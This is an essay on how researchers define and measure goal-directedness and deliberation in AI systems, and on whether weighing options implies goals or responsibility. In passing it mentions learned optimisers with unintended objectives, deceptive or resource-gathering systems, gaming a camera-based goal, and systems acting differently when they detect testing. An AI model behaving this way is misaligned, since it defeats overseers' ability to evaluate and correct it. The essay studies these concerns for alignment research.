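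P(a | s) = exp(β × U(a, s)) / Σ exp(β × U(a′, s))

U(a, s) is the utility expected from a, and the sum runs over all the available actions a′. The number β sets how reliably the system takes better actions. At β = 0 it acts at random, and a negative β describes a system that tends to take worse actions. The score is then:

MEG = max over β of the average of [ln P(a | s) − ln(1/n)]

Here a is the action the system took, n is the number of available actions, and the average runs over situations. Subtracting ln(1/n) gives a system that acts at random a score of zero. The score for a series of decisions is the sum of the scores for each decision.

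At the junction, let utility be the number of points. All three machines always take the 5-point branch, so the best prediction uses a β so large that P is practically 1. The score is ln 1 − ln(1/2) = ln 2, or about 0.69 nats (a nat is a unit of information, about 1.44 bits). Now suppose a machine takes the wrong branch 10 per cent of the time. The best β makes P equal to 0.9 for the better branch. Since the branches differ by 4 points, this means exp(4β) = 9, so β is about 0.55. The score is:

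0.9 × ln 0.9 + 0.1 × ln 0.1 + ln 2 ≈ 0.37

| Share of turns towards the 5-point token | Score in nats |
|---|---|
| 100% | 0.69 |
| 90% | 0.37 |
| 80% | 0.19 |
| 50% | 0 |
| 0% | 0.69 |

A few mistakes lower the score a lot. A machine that always takes the worse branch scores as highly as one that always takes the better branch. MacDermott and colleagues intended the equal scores, because consistently bad results are no more likely to be an accident than consistently good ones. They note that systems that do worse than chance could instead get negative scores.

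The options affect the score only through their number, n, which the researcher counts. If the builders add a third branch with no token, a machine that always picks the best branch scores ln 3, or about 1.10, even if nothing in the machine represents the new branch.

The score can still distinguish the junction machines if the researcher changes what the tokens are worth. When the 5-point token becomes worthless, the tracing machine scores 0.69 for the new utilities on the first trial with each map. The other two keep going to the worthless token and score −0.69 on the version of the measure that allows negative scores. MacDermott and colleagues acknowledge that their measure covers only the conditions in which someone observes the system, and suggest that changing those conditions might help distinguish true goals from spurious ones.

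They also tested the measure in a small grid where an agent had to reach a goal while wind pushed it towards a cliff. As they enlarged the goal area from one square to several, even the best possible behaviour scored lower for reaching it, because more ways of behaving would have done well. A high score is therefore evidence that the agent did not succeed by accident, and an easy goal provides less of that evidence.

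The choice of variables matters even more. Any system that always does the same thing in the same situation is perfectly goal-directed towards its own actions, so MacDermott and colleagues see little point in scoring a language model on how well it pursues the goal of producing its own text. Researchers have to score it on something the text affects, such as whether a program runs.

### How fully a model uses its abilities

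A system might score badly because it isn't trying or because it isn't able. Everitt, Gârbacea and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models*, try to separate these by comparing a model with itself:

goal-directedness = (actual result − random result) / (result with full use of its abilities − random result)

At the junction, random turns earn 3 points on average and perfect turns earn 5. A machine that turns the wrong way 10 per cent of the time earns 4.6. If it can read every map correctly, it could have earned 5, so its score is (4.6 − 3) / (5 − 3) = 0.8. If it can't avoid misreading 10 per cent of the maps, the most it could earn is 4.6, so its score is (4.6 − 3) / (4.6 − 3) = 1.

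Everitt and colleagues estimated what a model could do by splitting each task into parts and testing the parts separately. The tasks involved building towers from three to five blocks. In one, the model had to find the two tallest blocks with a noisy measuring tool that it could use any number of times. Every model measured each block fewer times when measuring was part of a larger task than when it was the whole task. Gemini 1.5 Pro measured each block once, wrote that it should probably take more measurements, and then built a poor pair of towers based on the measurements it had.

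In March and April 2025, Everitt and colleagues tested eight models that are now well out of date. Most fell short of full goal-directedness, and telling a model to "really go for it" helped only somewhat.

Another task comes close to testing deliberation. The model had to divide blocks of known heights into two towers as equal in height as possible. Everitt and colleagues separately measured how many arrangements the model could think of, how accurately it could work out a tower's height, and how well it could pick the best arrangement from a list. These are roughly the steps of generating options, predicting their outcomes and comparing them. Several models did as well on the whole task as their results on these three parts predicted.

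This is only indirect evidence that those models compared arrangements during the task, because a good rule of thumb, such as pairing the tallest block with the shortest, might work just as well. The models also needed a nudge in the prompt before they all reliably recognised that their first idea might not be the best. A model that considers only its first idea is merely reacting, however good that idea is.

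Persistence is hard to interpret for a similar reason. Everitt and colleagues counted how many times a model measured a single block before settling on an answer, much as psychologists time how long an animal keeps working for a reward. Weaker models sometimes got stuck repeating the same command, which made them appear highly persistent.

### Adapting when actions have different effects

According to Kenton and colleagues, an agent is a system that would change its policy if its actions affected the world differently. Their example is a mouse that can go left or right on a patch of ice. It ends up where it meant to go 75 per cent of the time and otherwise slides the opposite way. The cheese is on the right 90 per cent of the time. The chance of getting the cheese by trying to go right is:

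0.75 × 0.9 + 0.25 × 0.1 = 0.70

Trying to go left gives the mouse only a 0.30 chance of getting the cheese. If the ice becomes so slippery that the mouse slides the wrong way 75 per cent of the time, the chances for left and right swap. A mouse that wants cheese and knows about the ice will then try to go left. By contrast, a rock that blocks a pipe would behave the same way if the pipe were wider.

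Researchers can use further changes to distinguish a goal from a means to it. Suppose they change the setup so that the mouse's position no longer affects whether it gets cheese. If the mouse then stops adapting to the ice, it cared about its position only as a way to get cheese. Kenton and colleagues give an algorithm that uses many such experiments to identify which parts of a system are decisions and which are goals. They prove the algorithm correct under strong assumptions, including that agents respond optimally to every change.

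The mouse may discover a change by trial and error, so this definition covers learning as well as foresight. Suppose someone crosses the steering wires of the junction machines, so that "left" takes them right. The tracing machine can adapt on its next trip if it is told about the change. The cached-value machine will adapt eventually, as long as it sometimes tries the branch with the lower score. The cached-value machine is therefore an agent by this definition, although it fails the deliberation test.

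A system can also compare options without counting as an agent under Kenton and colleagues' definition. They say that a policy learned by trial and error is generally not an agent by itself once training has ended, because it won't adapt until someone trains it again. This probably applies to the Sokoban networks. If boxes suddenly moved when pulled instead of pushed, a trained network would presumably keep pushing, even though it compares routes well enough to abandon a blocked one.

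Whether the lookup machine and the thermostat count as agents depends on where one draws the boundary of the system. If a heater starts cooling the room, the existing thermostat keeps switching it on in the cold. But its designers would have built it differently had they known the heater would do this, so Kenton and colleagues count the thermostat together with the process that created it as an agent. In their view, simple agents often get much of their goal-directedness from whatever made them. Whether the thermostat alone is an agent therefore matters less for safety, since a training process can aim at an outcome even if the system it produces can't adapt.

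MacDermott and colleagues object that the algorithm needs someone to label certain variables, such as how slippery the ice is, as mechanisms. The same mouse counts as an agent in a model with those labels but not in an equivalent model without them. They also prefer a score to a yes-or-no answer.

In a post in the series Towards Causal Foundations of Safe AGI, MacDermott, Fox and colleagues write that an agent in the causal view has to be free to choose between options. This means only that a researcher can model its decision as a variable with more than one possible value. Mr Jones's sprinkler can be on or off, so he has two options. If the sprinkler breaks, he has no agency in a model that covers only his lawn, though he might in a model that includes the rest of the garden. The deliberation test, by contrast, requires Mr Jones himself to represent the options.

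The post also uses Dennett's classification of agents by whether they adapt through evolution, experience, planning or learning from others. The cached-value machine adapts through experience and the tracing machine through planning. On this view, deliberation is one way of adapting, usually faster than trial and error.

Another measure, empowerment, depends more directly on how many options lead to different outcomes. Wilson, Albarracin and colleagues (2026), in *Active Inference*, define it as the most information that a system's actions can carry about what it expects to observe next. If two branches lead reliably to two different tokens, empowerment is 1 bit. If a slippery floor sends the machine down the wrong branch 20 per cent of the time, empowerment falls to about 0.28 bits, and if both branches lead to the same place, it is zero. Wilson and colleagues calculate it from the system's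 own model, so of the three junction machines only the tracing machine would have any empowerment. But a machine with the same model that turned at random would have just as much, because empowerment measures what a system could bring about, not how it chooses.

### Searching for search

In *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (2019), Hubinger and colleagues give the definition closest to the deliberation test. They call a system an optimiser if it searches internally through possible outputs, plans or strategies for ones that score well on an objective it explicitly represents. They worry that training might produce a network that is itself an optimiser, but with a different objective from the one its developers trained it on.

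The tracing machine and a chess program that looks ahead are optimisers under this definition, but lookup tables aren't. Gradient descent also counts, because it searches for network settings that reduce errors, although it fails the deliberation test. The definition can also be stricter than the test, because it requires an explicit objective. The Sokoban network drops routes that don't work, but researchers haven't found evidence that it scores working routes by length, so it is unclear whether it meets this requirement.

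The older distinction in AI between deliberative and reactive architectures does not depend on whether a system compares options. *Defining AI Agents* (Lassiter and Bent, 2026) explains that a deliberative architecture reasons with an internal symbolic model of its surroundings, whereas a reactive one has only rules that link conditions to actions. A program that reasons its way to a single plan is deliberative in this sense even if it never considers a second plan.

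Few studies have combined behavioural measures with analysis of a language model's internals. *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* does so for the grid agent described earlier, which ran on GPT-OSS-20B, a small open-weight model from OpenAI. In one version, the model had to fetch a key to open a locked door that blocked the way to the goal, and it succeeded every time. When the researchers removed the door, making the key useless, the model still picked it up in 17 per cent of runs, and 75 per cent of its mistaken moves were towards the key.

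In a third version, two equally short routes led to the goal and a useless key lay on one of them. The model picked up the key 67.3 per cent of the time. It reached the goal in 71.4 per cent of runs, compared with 75.5 per cent when there was no key. The researchers suggest that the model may have learned from its training text that keys usually matter in games. Its preference for the route with the key doesn't show whether it compared the two routes.

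The researchers also trained a probe to reconstruct the grid from the model's activations, and it classified about 70 to 75 per cent of the squares correctly. On average, 58 per cent of the moves that were mistakes on the real grid would have been correct on the reconstructed one. Some of the model's failures may therefore come from a wrong picture of the grid rather than the lack of a goal. But this is weak support, because two of the four moves in an open grid often lead closer to the goal, so some mistakes will count as correct by chance if the reconstruction slightly misplaces the goal. Overall, the model's moves also fitted the real grid better than the reconstructed one.

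Another probe predicted the model's next move correctly 41.5 per cent of the time before the model reasoned and 66.5 per cent afterwards. Before reasoning, it predicted the first five moves correctly in 7.3 per cent of cases, compared with about 0.1 per cent by guessing, so the activations contain some information about the route the model will take. The researchers did not probe for routes that the model rejected. They also altered activations to change the represented position of the goal or the model. This changed the model's choices only when they altered every layer at once, so they could not trace a choice to any particular representation.

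Some researchers use long checklists instead of a single definition. In *Initial results of the Digital Consciousness Model*, Shiller, Duffy and colleagues (2026) estimate whether a system is conscious, not whether it is an agent. Experts judge how likely a system is to have each of 206 indicators, such as representing itself, and the model combines their answers under 13 views of what consciousness is. Such a checklist could include considering alternative plans as one piece of evidence among many. Experts would still have to judge what counts as considering a plan.

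### Goals in the eye of the beholder

In *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder*, Rajcic and Søgaard (2025) argue that nobody can measure goal-directedness objectively. They think a score shows only how well a researcher's formal model fits a system, and that a different model would give a different score.

Rajcic and Søgaard's main argument is about how finely to describe a goal. A mouse that runs towards cheese might be trying to get that piece, get any cheese, end its hunger, or keep the cheese from another mouse. At the junction, "wants the 5-point token" and "wants as many points as possible" predict the same turns on all twenty maps. They add that the measures assume a single agent in a passive environment. If two mice compete for the cheese, each has to predict what the other will do, and the calculations soon become too large.

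A machine's behavior can fit several descriptions of its goal, but experiments can narrow them down. If the 5-point token becomes worthless, only a machine whose goal is points will turn the other way. Researchers can never rule out every alternative goal, just as physicists can never rule out every alternative theory, but they can rule out the ones that would matter. For example, they can test whether a cleaning robot's goal is a clean room or only a room that looks clean to its camera.

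Rajcic and Søgaard also give cases in which they think the measures fail. In one, the grid contains no cheese, so wandering at random is as good a way to pursue cheese as any other. This case seems less damaging, because MacDermott and colleagues prove that a system scores zero for any goal it can't affect, which is reasonable when the behaviour provides no evidence either way. A mouse that ends up in a black hole whichever way it goes also scores zero for the goal of reaching the black hole, because all its actions have the same utility.

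The researchers who built the measures accept that the results depend partly on the observer. Orseau and colleagues say that the probability of agency depends on what the observer knows and which explanations the observer considers. In one of their trials, the triangle headed for one balloon and then turned towards another. Their method classified it as an agent if the observer allowed for a change of goal, and as a device otherwise. MacDermott and colleagues describe their score as the evidence that a chosen set of variables provides.

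The scores depend on the choice of utility function, available actions and conditions, but they are not arbitrary. Two researchers who agree on all three will both give a score of 0.37 to a machine that errs 10 per cent of the time. Dennett made a similar reply about the Wall Street brokers.

Rajcic and Søgaard don't think looking inside a system avoids the problem. Systems can pursue the same goal through quite different mechanisms, and a goal may lie partly outside the system. For example, a mouse that represents only "something yellow" may still be searching for cheese. They also cite work on mice whose brain cells track progress through a task without representing its goal, so a probe for stored goals would miss the goal.

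Rajcic and Søgaard trained up to 1,000 small networks on one of two simple tasks, then trained probes to identify each network's task from its weights. The probes did no better than chance. Rajcic and Søgaard conclude that networks don't encode goals directly, but they admit that the probes may be at fault. The experiment compared weights across many separate networks, and these can differ greatly even when the networks do the same thing. Probes that read activations within a single Sokoban network found its planned routes, and altering those activations changed where the player went. The Sokoban result shows that probes can find some plans, though it doesn't provide a general way to detect goals.

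Rajcic and Søgaard would prefer to test systems in realistic simulations and watch for harmful behaviour, without attributing goals to the systems. But they also say they could accept the measures as practical tools if researchers stated their assumptions and kept to suitable cases, so there is less disagreement than their title suggests.

Their objection has less force against the deliberation test, which is about a process. Whether a tic-tac-toe program works out where two moves lead before it plays doesn't depend on whether an observer thinks it wants to win or to avoid losing. Observers still have to agree on which system they are testing and what its activations represent, and both can be hard when the system is a neural network.

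### Verdicts on four systems

Kenton et al. and Orseau et al. discuss the thermostat, but most of the other verdicts below come from applying each definition to systems that its authors didn't test. The measures disagree most about the lookup-table program, which is like Ken Thompson's chess endgame tables, because it plays towards a win as reliably as possible but doesn't compare options while it plays. "Empowerment" here means empowerment according to the system's own predictions.

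| Measure | Thermostat | Chess by lookup table | Chess by search | Language-model agent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agent or device | Borderline | Agent | Agent | Agent, if a goal predicts its actions better than a simple rule |
| Maximum entropy goal-directedness | High for room temperature | High for winning | High for winning | Varies with the goal and the task |
| Use of its abilities | Full, if it works properly | Full | Full or nearly full | Often partial in tests from 2025 |
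| Adapts when its actions have different effects | Only together with its designers | Only together with whatever fills the table | Yes, if it can receive new rules | Yes, for changes that it learns about and responds to |
| Empowerment | None | None | High in most positions | Not yet measured |
| Internal search for a high score | No | No | Yes | Unsettled for the model alone |
| Deliberation test | No | No | Yes | Unsettled for the model alone; yes if surrounding software compares predicted outcomes and acts on the result |

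## Whether weighing options is necessary or sufficient for having goals

A program that plays chess from a lookup table scores as highly for pursuing a win as one that searches, although it never compares two moves. So either a system can have a goal without deliberating, or this program has no goal and its score is misleading. The argument that goals require deliberation runs roughly as follows:

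1. A system has a goal only if it pursues an outcome flexibly, changing what it does when a different action would serve that outcome better.
2. To do this, it must know what its actions lead to.
3. To use that knowledge, it must compare its actions by what they lead to.
4. So any system with a goal weighs its options.

The LessWrong post *What Environment Properties Select Agents For World-Modeling?* similarly argues that goal-driven behaviour requires at least an internal goal, a model of the world, and a way to run that model repeatedly while searching for the best action.

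Knowing where actions lead doesn't obviously require comparing them. A walker who works backwards from a summit to the path at her feet knows where that path leads and can take it without considering another. Defenders of the argument could reply that she would look for another path if this one were blocked. But then having a goal requires only being able to weigh options, not actually weighing them.

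Skilled habits also suggest that weighing options isn't necessary for having a goal. McCarthy's tennis player no longer thinks about where to place a return, but she still wants to win the point. It would be odd if she lost that goal by practising. She can still weigh options when a habit stops working, as she might if her opponent began to anticipate her shots. Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025), in *General agents contain world models*, accept that slow, deliberate planning isn't necessary in every situation, because people also handle new tasks with quick rules of thumb.

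### Block's conversation machine

In *Psychologism and Behaviorism*, the philosopher Ned Block imagines a machine that relies only on stored conversations. Its programmers list every possible hour-long typed conversation in which one party always replies sensibly. When you type a sentence, the machine finds the conversations that begin with it, picks one at random and types the next line. After your second sentence, it does the same with the conversations that begin with all three lines so far, and so on. Block thinks the machine has the intelligence of a toaster, even though it would reply sensibly to anything you typed.

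Block considers the objection that such a machine is impossible. If there are 10¹⁵ meaningful sentences of twenty words, and an hour's conversation takes about 100 of them, there are 10¹⁵⁰⁰ possible conversations, far more than the number of particles in the universe. Block replies that the machine only has to be logically possible, because he is attacking a definition of intelligence as the capacity to reply sensibly to anything.

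Suppose you tell the machine that the local shop has run out of Aunt Bertha's favourite tea, and it types that she will take the bus into town to buy some. If having a goal just means responding like this, the machine has one without weighing options. Block says that all the intelligence it shows belongs to its programmers. He compares the machine to a man who plays good chess against two grandmasters at once by copying each one's moves against the other. He could also say that the machine's goals belong to its programmers.

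Even if Block is right, his machine gives little support to the view that goals require weighing options. It shows that one kind of inner process isn't enough for intelligence, not that any particular kind is required. Block says that Martians who behaved like us could be intelligent even if they processed information quite differently. Many processes between looking up a reply and comparing options may be enough for having a goal.

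Some philosophers also dispute Block's reasoning. *Behaviorism and psychologism* argues that the machine's verbal behaviour, not its inner process, shows that it lacks intelligence. McDermott (2013), in *On The Claim That A Table-Lookup Program Could Pass The Turing Test*, argues that we can't assume the machine lacks intelligence. He says people look at the trivial program that searches the table when they should consider the whole table. If a computer program could model a human mind, automatic rules for rewriting programs could in principle turn that program into such a table, without anyone thinking up the replies. McDermott concludes that we should grant the table whatever mental states we would grant the original program.

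### A policy that no longer looks ahead

Engineers could similarly store the tracing machine's answers for the twenty maps in a table. The result would be the lookup machine, which doesn't adapt when a token loses its value. A defender of the necessity argument could therefore say that the table stores the results of pursuing a goal without having the goal.

This reply is weaker if the engineers instead train a neural network to copy the tracing machine. They could train it on millions of maps with different token values, until it gave the right turn at once. The network would then respond to news about a token's value, as long as the new value resembled those in its training. It might have learned to trace the branches internally, much as the Sokoban networks learned to build routes, or to use a shortcut that doesn't compare outcomes. Either way, it would pursue points flexibly across the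 changes its training covered. If that is enough flexibility for having a goal, weighing options isn't necessary.

The alignment researcher Scott Garrabrant asks whether agent-like behaviour implies agent-like architecture. Garrabrant doesn't treat a giant lookup table as an immediate counterexample, because finding its entries may require an agent-like process. Ken Thompson's chess tables fit this suggestion, since the program that filled them compared positions. But if the agent-like architecture can belong to the process that produced a system, a positive answer to Garrabrant's question wouldn't show that the system itself weighs options.

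*Towards a formalization of the agent structure problem* tries to state the question mathematically. It provisionally defines agent-like structure as a model of the world, a planner that proposes actions and uses the model to predict their outcomes, and a set of values that selects among those outcomes, which is very close to deliberation. It proposes running many policies in many environments, keeping those that perform well, and proving how much of this structure they must have. The environments have to vary because a simple rule can be enough in some of them, such as following the left-hand wall in a maze without loops, which always succeeds.

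The post suggests excluding lookup tables by limiting the length of a policy's description. A table needs a row for every sequence of observations, so with two possible observations at each step, 100 steps require 2¹⁰⁰ rows, or about 10³⁰. The post doesn't offer a theorem or a conjecture precise enough to prove, and its author would find a disproof as exciting as a proof.

A length limit rules out Block's machine but not necessarily a trained network, which can be far shorter than a lookup table. *Agency cannot be a purely quantum phenomenon* (2025) overlooks this possibility when it argues that because lookup tables are impractical, systems in complex settings must model the world continuously as they act. Fang and Rajan's network found rewards in unfamiliar mazes without a giant table and, as far as the researchers could tell, without predicting several moves ahead.

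*Agency cannot be a purely quantum phenomenon* points out that a system that relies on stored responses can only interpolate crudely when it faces a new type of goal. The LessWrong post on world-modelling similarly argues that pattern-matching fails when a system can't work out the best policy by interpolating between a fairly small number of examples. These arguments make it likely, but don't prove, that a system that copes with very unfamiliar situations predicts the results of its actions.

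### A theorem about world models

Richens and colleagues have proved a version of the claim that flexible agents must know what their actions lead to. In their theorem, a model is an estimate of the probability that each action in each state leads to each possible next state. This is a stronger sense of "model" than in the older good regulator theorem, which is famous for supposedly showing that anything that controls a system must be a model of it. Richens and colleagues point out that even a policy of doing the same thing in every situation would count as a model under the older theorem.

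The theorem makes these assumptions:

- The environment has a finite number of states and at least two actions, its probabilities never change, and the agent can get from any state to any other.
- The agent observes the whole state and doesn't choose at random.
- The agent can receive different goals. A goal may require it to reach certain states or take certain actions in order, and may offer a choice between such sequences.
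- For every goal with up to n steps, the agent's chance of success is at least 1 − δ times the best possible chance.

Let P be the true probability of some transition and P̂ the estimate that an outsider can work out from the agent's policy. If n is greater than 1, then:

|P̂ − P| ≤ √[2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ))]

If P is 0.8 and δ is 0.1, the error is at most about 0.19 for an agent that can handle goals with up to 11 steps, and at most about 0.06 for one that can handle up to 101 steps. So an agent that can achieve longer goals must have learned more about its environment, even if it often fails.

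To find the estimate, the outsider gives the agent goals that work like bets. Suppose the floor at the fork is slippery, so that turning left takes the agent down the left branch only 80 per cent of the time, and a track leads back to the fork. The outsider asks the agent to try turning left ten times, and to end up on the left branch either at most r times or more than r times. The agent's first action commits it to one of these alternatives.

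If r is 7, "at most 7" has a 32 per cent chance of success, so a perfect agent will bet on "more than 7". If r is 8, "at most 8" has a 62 per cent chance, so it will switch to "at most 8". From the switch alone, you can infer that the probability of ending up on the left is between about 0.74 and 0.84. With 100 tries, the range would narrow to between about 0.79 and 0.80. If the agent sometimes makes the worse bet, the estimate is less precise.

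Richens and colleagues also tested the method on agents trained in a random environment with 20 states and 5 actions. Every agent failed completely at some goals, so the theorem gave no guarantee for any of them. The method still recovered the environment's probabilities with a low average error, and the error fell as the agents learned to achieve longer goals.

The assumptions exclude many of the systems discussed so far. The theorem requires that the agent can get from every state to every other, but in Sokoban a box pushed into a corner stays there. It also requires an agent that can pursue a wide range of goals, and the junction machines pursue only one. Richens and colleagues also prove that an agent that pursues only immediate outcomes needn't have learned any of these probabilities, even if it always acts as well as possible.

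*General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (Cifuentes, 2026) extends the result to agents that act partly at random or can't observe everything. An agent that acts partly at random must still learn about its environment, though the randomness makes the estimates less precise. Cifuentes also shows that a smaller set of goals, each with at most two alternatives, is enough.

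The theorems in Nayebi's *What Capable Agents Must Know* (2026) require only that an agent perform well on average across a suitable set of goals. Nayebi emphasises that no theorem of this kind can show that an agent must make distinctions its goals never test. *World Models in Pieces* (2026) shows that if an agent isn't competent across the relevant goals, its policy may fit several models of the environment. An outsider could then construct a false model that still explains the agent's behaviour.

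### Why having a model isn't enough

Richens and colleagues say that their theorem shows that a model exists in the agent's policy, not that the agent uses it to plan. More generally, the theorem can't show that an agent compares options, because the outsider's calculation in the proof uses only the agent's policy. Two agents with the same policy therefore yield the same model, even if one looks ahead and the other reads its actions from a table.

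In the same way, written directions between every pair of addresses in a town would contain its street map, in the sense that you could reconstruct the map from them. But someone following the directions wouldn't have to compare routes.

An agent could pick the likelier alternative in each bet without comparing the two. It could learn through practice to start with one action when r is low and another when r is high, without estimating either probability at the time. Even an agent with an explicit model, such as DreamerV2, may act without using it.

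The theorem therefore supports the claim that general agents must know what their actions lead to, but not that they must compare those actions. Comparing options may still be the most practical way to pursue goals in a wide range of new situations. Deliberation would then be common among very capable agents without being part of what having a goal is.

### From weighing options to having a goal

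The argument in the other direction starts from a system that passes the deliberation test:

1. The system ranks the predicted outcomes of its actions by some standard.
2. It takes the action whose predicted outcome ranks highest.
3. A system that acts in order to bring about outcomes that meet a standard has a goal.
4. So a system that deliberates has a goal.

This seems right for greedy John, because his goal is wealth and he takes the action that he predicts will leave him wealthier. A route planner is a harder case because it predicts how long each route will take and recommends the fastest, but it is the driver who wants to arrive.

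*Decomposing agency capabilities without desires* divides agency into goals, the power to act, awareness of the situation, and the capacity to plan. It uses Google Maps as an example of a system that supplies planning capacity, and argues that a system could make useful plans for a user's goals without having goals of its own. People can also plan without adopting the goal, as when someone works out the easiest way to break into their own house without wanting to break in.

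On a strict reading of the deliberation test, the route planner isn't a counterexample, because the routes are the driver's options, not the planner's. The planner's own actions are to display one route or another, and it doesn't usually predict what would follow from each display. If engineers connected it to a self-driving car, the routes would be options for the combined system. That system would have the goal of reaching the destination even if a passenger chose the destination, just as an employee can have a goal that an employer set.

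Now suppose the tracing machine tosses a coin before each trial. On heads, the machine ranks more points above fewer, and on tails it reverses that ranking. It then traces both branches and takes the one that ranks higher. The machine passes the test on every trial, but over many trials it reaches the 5-point token only about half the time, as it would if it chose its turn by coin toss.

If you can see the coin, you can predict every turn by assuming that the machine wants more points after heads and fewer after tails. If you can't see it, points don't help you predict which way the machine will turn, and its maximum entropy goal-directedness towards points is zero. It seems best to say that the machine has a goal on each trial but no lasting goal. The argument therefore works, but the goal it establishes may last for only a single choice.

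### Persistence, a stake and control

Most projects take more than one choice. If the coin-tossing machine faced ten forks in a row and tossed the coin before each, it would apply the same standard at all ten only once in 512 attempts on average, and it would often undo its own progress. Predicting whether a system will carry out a long plan therefore requires evidence that its standard persists, which a single episode of deliberation doesn't provide. The deceptive or resource-gathering systems that worry alignment researchers would usually need persistent goals.

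Persistence alone doesn't make a goal the system's own. A route planner typically computes a new route to the same destination each time the driver misses a turn, but it drops that destination as soon as the driver enters another.

A system does not seem to need a stake in the outcome to have a goal, though some people would require one, like the stake an animal has in finding food. The executor of a will can aim to distribute an estate properly without inheriting anything. One could say the executor has a stake in doing the job well, but if caring about the result counts as a stake, the requirement adds little to having a goal. A stake seems more relevant to whether failure would be bad for the system.

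Control over the outcome isn't necessary for having a goal either. Block discusses the standard objection that paralysed people can be in pain without being disposed to show it, and a paralysed person can also want a glass of water without being able to reach for it. The deliberation test requires some control, since the system's comparison of options has to determine what it does. The test is therefore useful for finding goals that guide action, but a system that fails it for lack of control might still have a goal.

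### When to look inside a system

Even if deliberation is neither necessary for having a goal nor enough for a lasting one, knowing whether a system deliberates can help predict its behavior. Two systems that behave alike today may behave differently when circumstances change. McDermott remarks that a table version of an intelligent program would have the same intelligence but a shorter lifespan. If the table covers an hour of conversation, the two could be indistinguishable for that hour, but only the original program could continue afterward.

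Researchers may be able to predict what a system will do from its behaviour alone if they can test it in conditions like those it will meet in use. Suppose a machine turns the right way on 100 new maps, drawn at random from the kind it will encounter. If its true error rate were 3 per cent, it would have less than a 5 per cent chance of making no mistakes. Researchers can therefore be fairly confident that its error rate is below 3 per cent, without knowing whether it traces the branches or uses a shortcut. Where they can safely change a token's value or block a branch, they can also test how the machine responds, as psychologists do with animals in devaluation experiments.

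The same 100 successes are weak evidence of how a machine would respond to a kind of change that none of the maps included. Evidence about the mechanism is more useful here, because researchers who know whether a machine traces the branches or follows a stored rule can predict whether it will turn differently after learning that a token is worthless.

Examining a system's internals is also valuable when a test would be dangerous or when nobody can reproduce the real conditions. Rajcic and Søgaard favour simulations partly because letting a dangerous system act in the real world would be irresponsible. But they acknowledge that a simulation is informative only if it resembles real use, and that the ways people use AI agents keep changing. A system might also behave differently if it detects that it is in a simulation.

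However, internal evidence has to be good enough to support the prediction. A probe that finds information about two outcomes doesn't show that the system will act on the better one, as Leela's forgotten puzzles illustrate. A system that does compare outcomes may also predict them badly in new conditions, and a simple habit could then serve it better.

The two kinds of evidence are also complementary. Richens and colleagues' method needs only an agent's responses to different goals, so outsiders could use it on a system whose internal numbers are secret. But if an agent models its surroundings well and plans badly, the method may miss knowledge that a probe might find. Researchers who found accurate predictions that the agent wasn't using would have reason to expect its behaviour to change sharply if further training taught it to use them.

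## Whether weighing options makes a system responsible

Suppose researchers have good evidence that a system compared its options and acted on the comparison. Someone might then hold it responsible on these grounds:

1. The system represented several actions and chose one by comparing what they would lead to.
2. A system that chooses in this way controls what it does.
3. A system that controls what it does is responsible for it.
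4. So a system that deliberates is responsible for what it does.

The tracing machine that injures a worker on the left branch of map 7 seems to be a counterexample to the claim that weighing options makes a system responsible. It would be odd to resent the machine or demand that it explain itself, even if it predicted the injury.

### McCarthy on insanity and blame

McCarthy would not have accepted the argument. He thinks praise and blame require extra structure, including a way of marking actions or outcomes as good or bad. Nothing in greedy John's theory, for example, marks theft as wrong.

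McCarthy adds that blaming people means taking account of human peculiarities that robots need not share. His example is a man with schizophrenia who believes the CIA has planted a radio in his brain and kills someone he thinks is a CIA agent. A court would find him not guilty by reason of insanity. A robot could have the same excuse only if engineers programmed it with something like schizophrenia, and they would have no reason to do that except to imitate the illness.

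However, McCarthy sees his own criterion in the older McNaghten test of insanity, which he describes as excusing a person "unable to understand the nature and consequences of his acts". Someone who can't work out what an action leads to can't compare actions by their consequences.

The deliberation test matches the legal test for responsibility less closely than it seems to, because it doesn't require accurate predictions. The man with the imaginary radio might have weighed killing the supposed agent against going to the police, and wrongly predicted that the police would hand him over to the CIA. He would pass the deliberation test and still deserve to be excused. The English insanity rule of 1843 also excuses people who didn't know that what they were doing was wrong, and comparing consequences doesn't provide that knowledge.

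McCarthy leaves open whether all praise and blame for robots is artificial. He notes that someone might praise a robot simply to get it to repeat what it did. Such praise would be a way of adjusting the robot and wouldn't imply that the robot deserved it.

### List's three conditions for free will

The philosopher Christian List defends a good part of the argument. List (2024), in *Can AI systems have free will?*, proposes that a system has free will if it meets three conditions:

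- Intentional agency: it pursues goals on the basis of states such as beliefs and desires.
- Alternative possibilities: it sometimes has more than one course of action that it could take.
- Causal control: its beliefs, desires and intentions make the difference to what it does.

List tests whether a system meets these conditions by asking what best explains its behaviour, an approach he takes from Dennett. When political scientists explain why someone voted for a party, they assume that she had several options, evaluated them against what she wanted, and chose on that basis. If the best explanation of an AI system's behaviour takes the same form, we have good reason to think that the system has alternatives too.

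List doesn't think a deterministic program rules out having several possible actions. The exact state of a computer's circuits may allow only one next action. But an explanation in terms of beliefs and goals groups many of those exact states together, and more than one action may be possible given those beliefs and goals.

For List, a mental state controls an action only if the person would not have acted that way without it, and would have acted the same way with it in other similar circumstances. Suppose List intends to vote yes in a committee and raises his arm. He would not have raised it without the intention, and with the intention he would have raised it even if he had been sitting in a different chair. The exact pattern of activity in his brain doesn't control the vote in this sense, because a slightly different pattern that carried the same intention would also have raised his arm.

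The tracing machine's comparison of predicted points meets this standard. Reversing the comparison makes the machine turn right, while repainting the track without changing the comparison leaves it turning left. So a system that deliberates seems to control its act, provided that the comparison determines what it does. Researchers have to check that it does, as Leela's forgotten puzzles show.

Someone might object that the builders chose the machine's ranking of outcomes, so they control what it does. List considers a similar demand of people, that they control everything that formed their characters. Judges don't require this of defendants, and if they did, nobody would be responsible for anything.

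List's conditions differ from the deliberation test. He counts anything from slow deliberation to instinct as evaluating options, so a system might meet his conditions without predicting any outcomes. He also denies free will to a chess computer that considers every legal move, whereas McCarthy ascribes a little to it. List argues that we could describe the computer equally well as following a rule that takes each position to the next, without mentioning choice.

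He concedes in a footnote that this description may not remove choice if the rule has to refer to the program's objective. The concession seems important because nobody could write out the rule position by position for a whole game of chess. In practice, we would have to state the rule as playing the move the program scores highest.

List rejects the argument's conclusion about responsibility. He thinks moral responsibility requires both free will and a capacity for moral thought. Other animals may have free will, but they arguably lack this capacity. AI systems with free will might eventually become candidates for responsibility if their designers also made them capable of moral thought.

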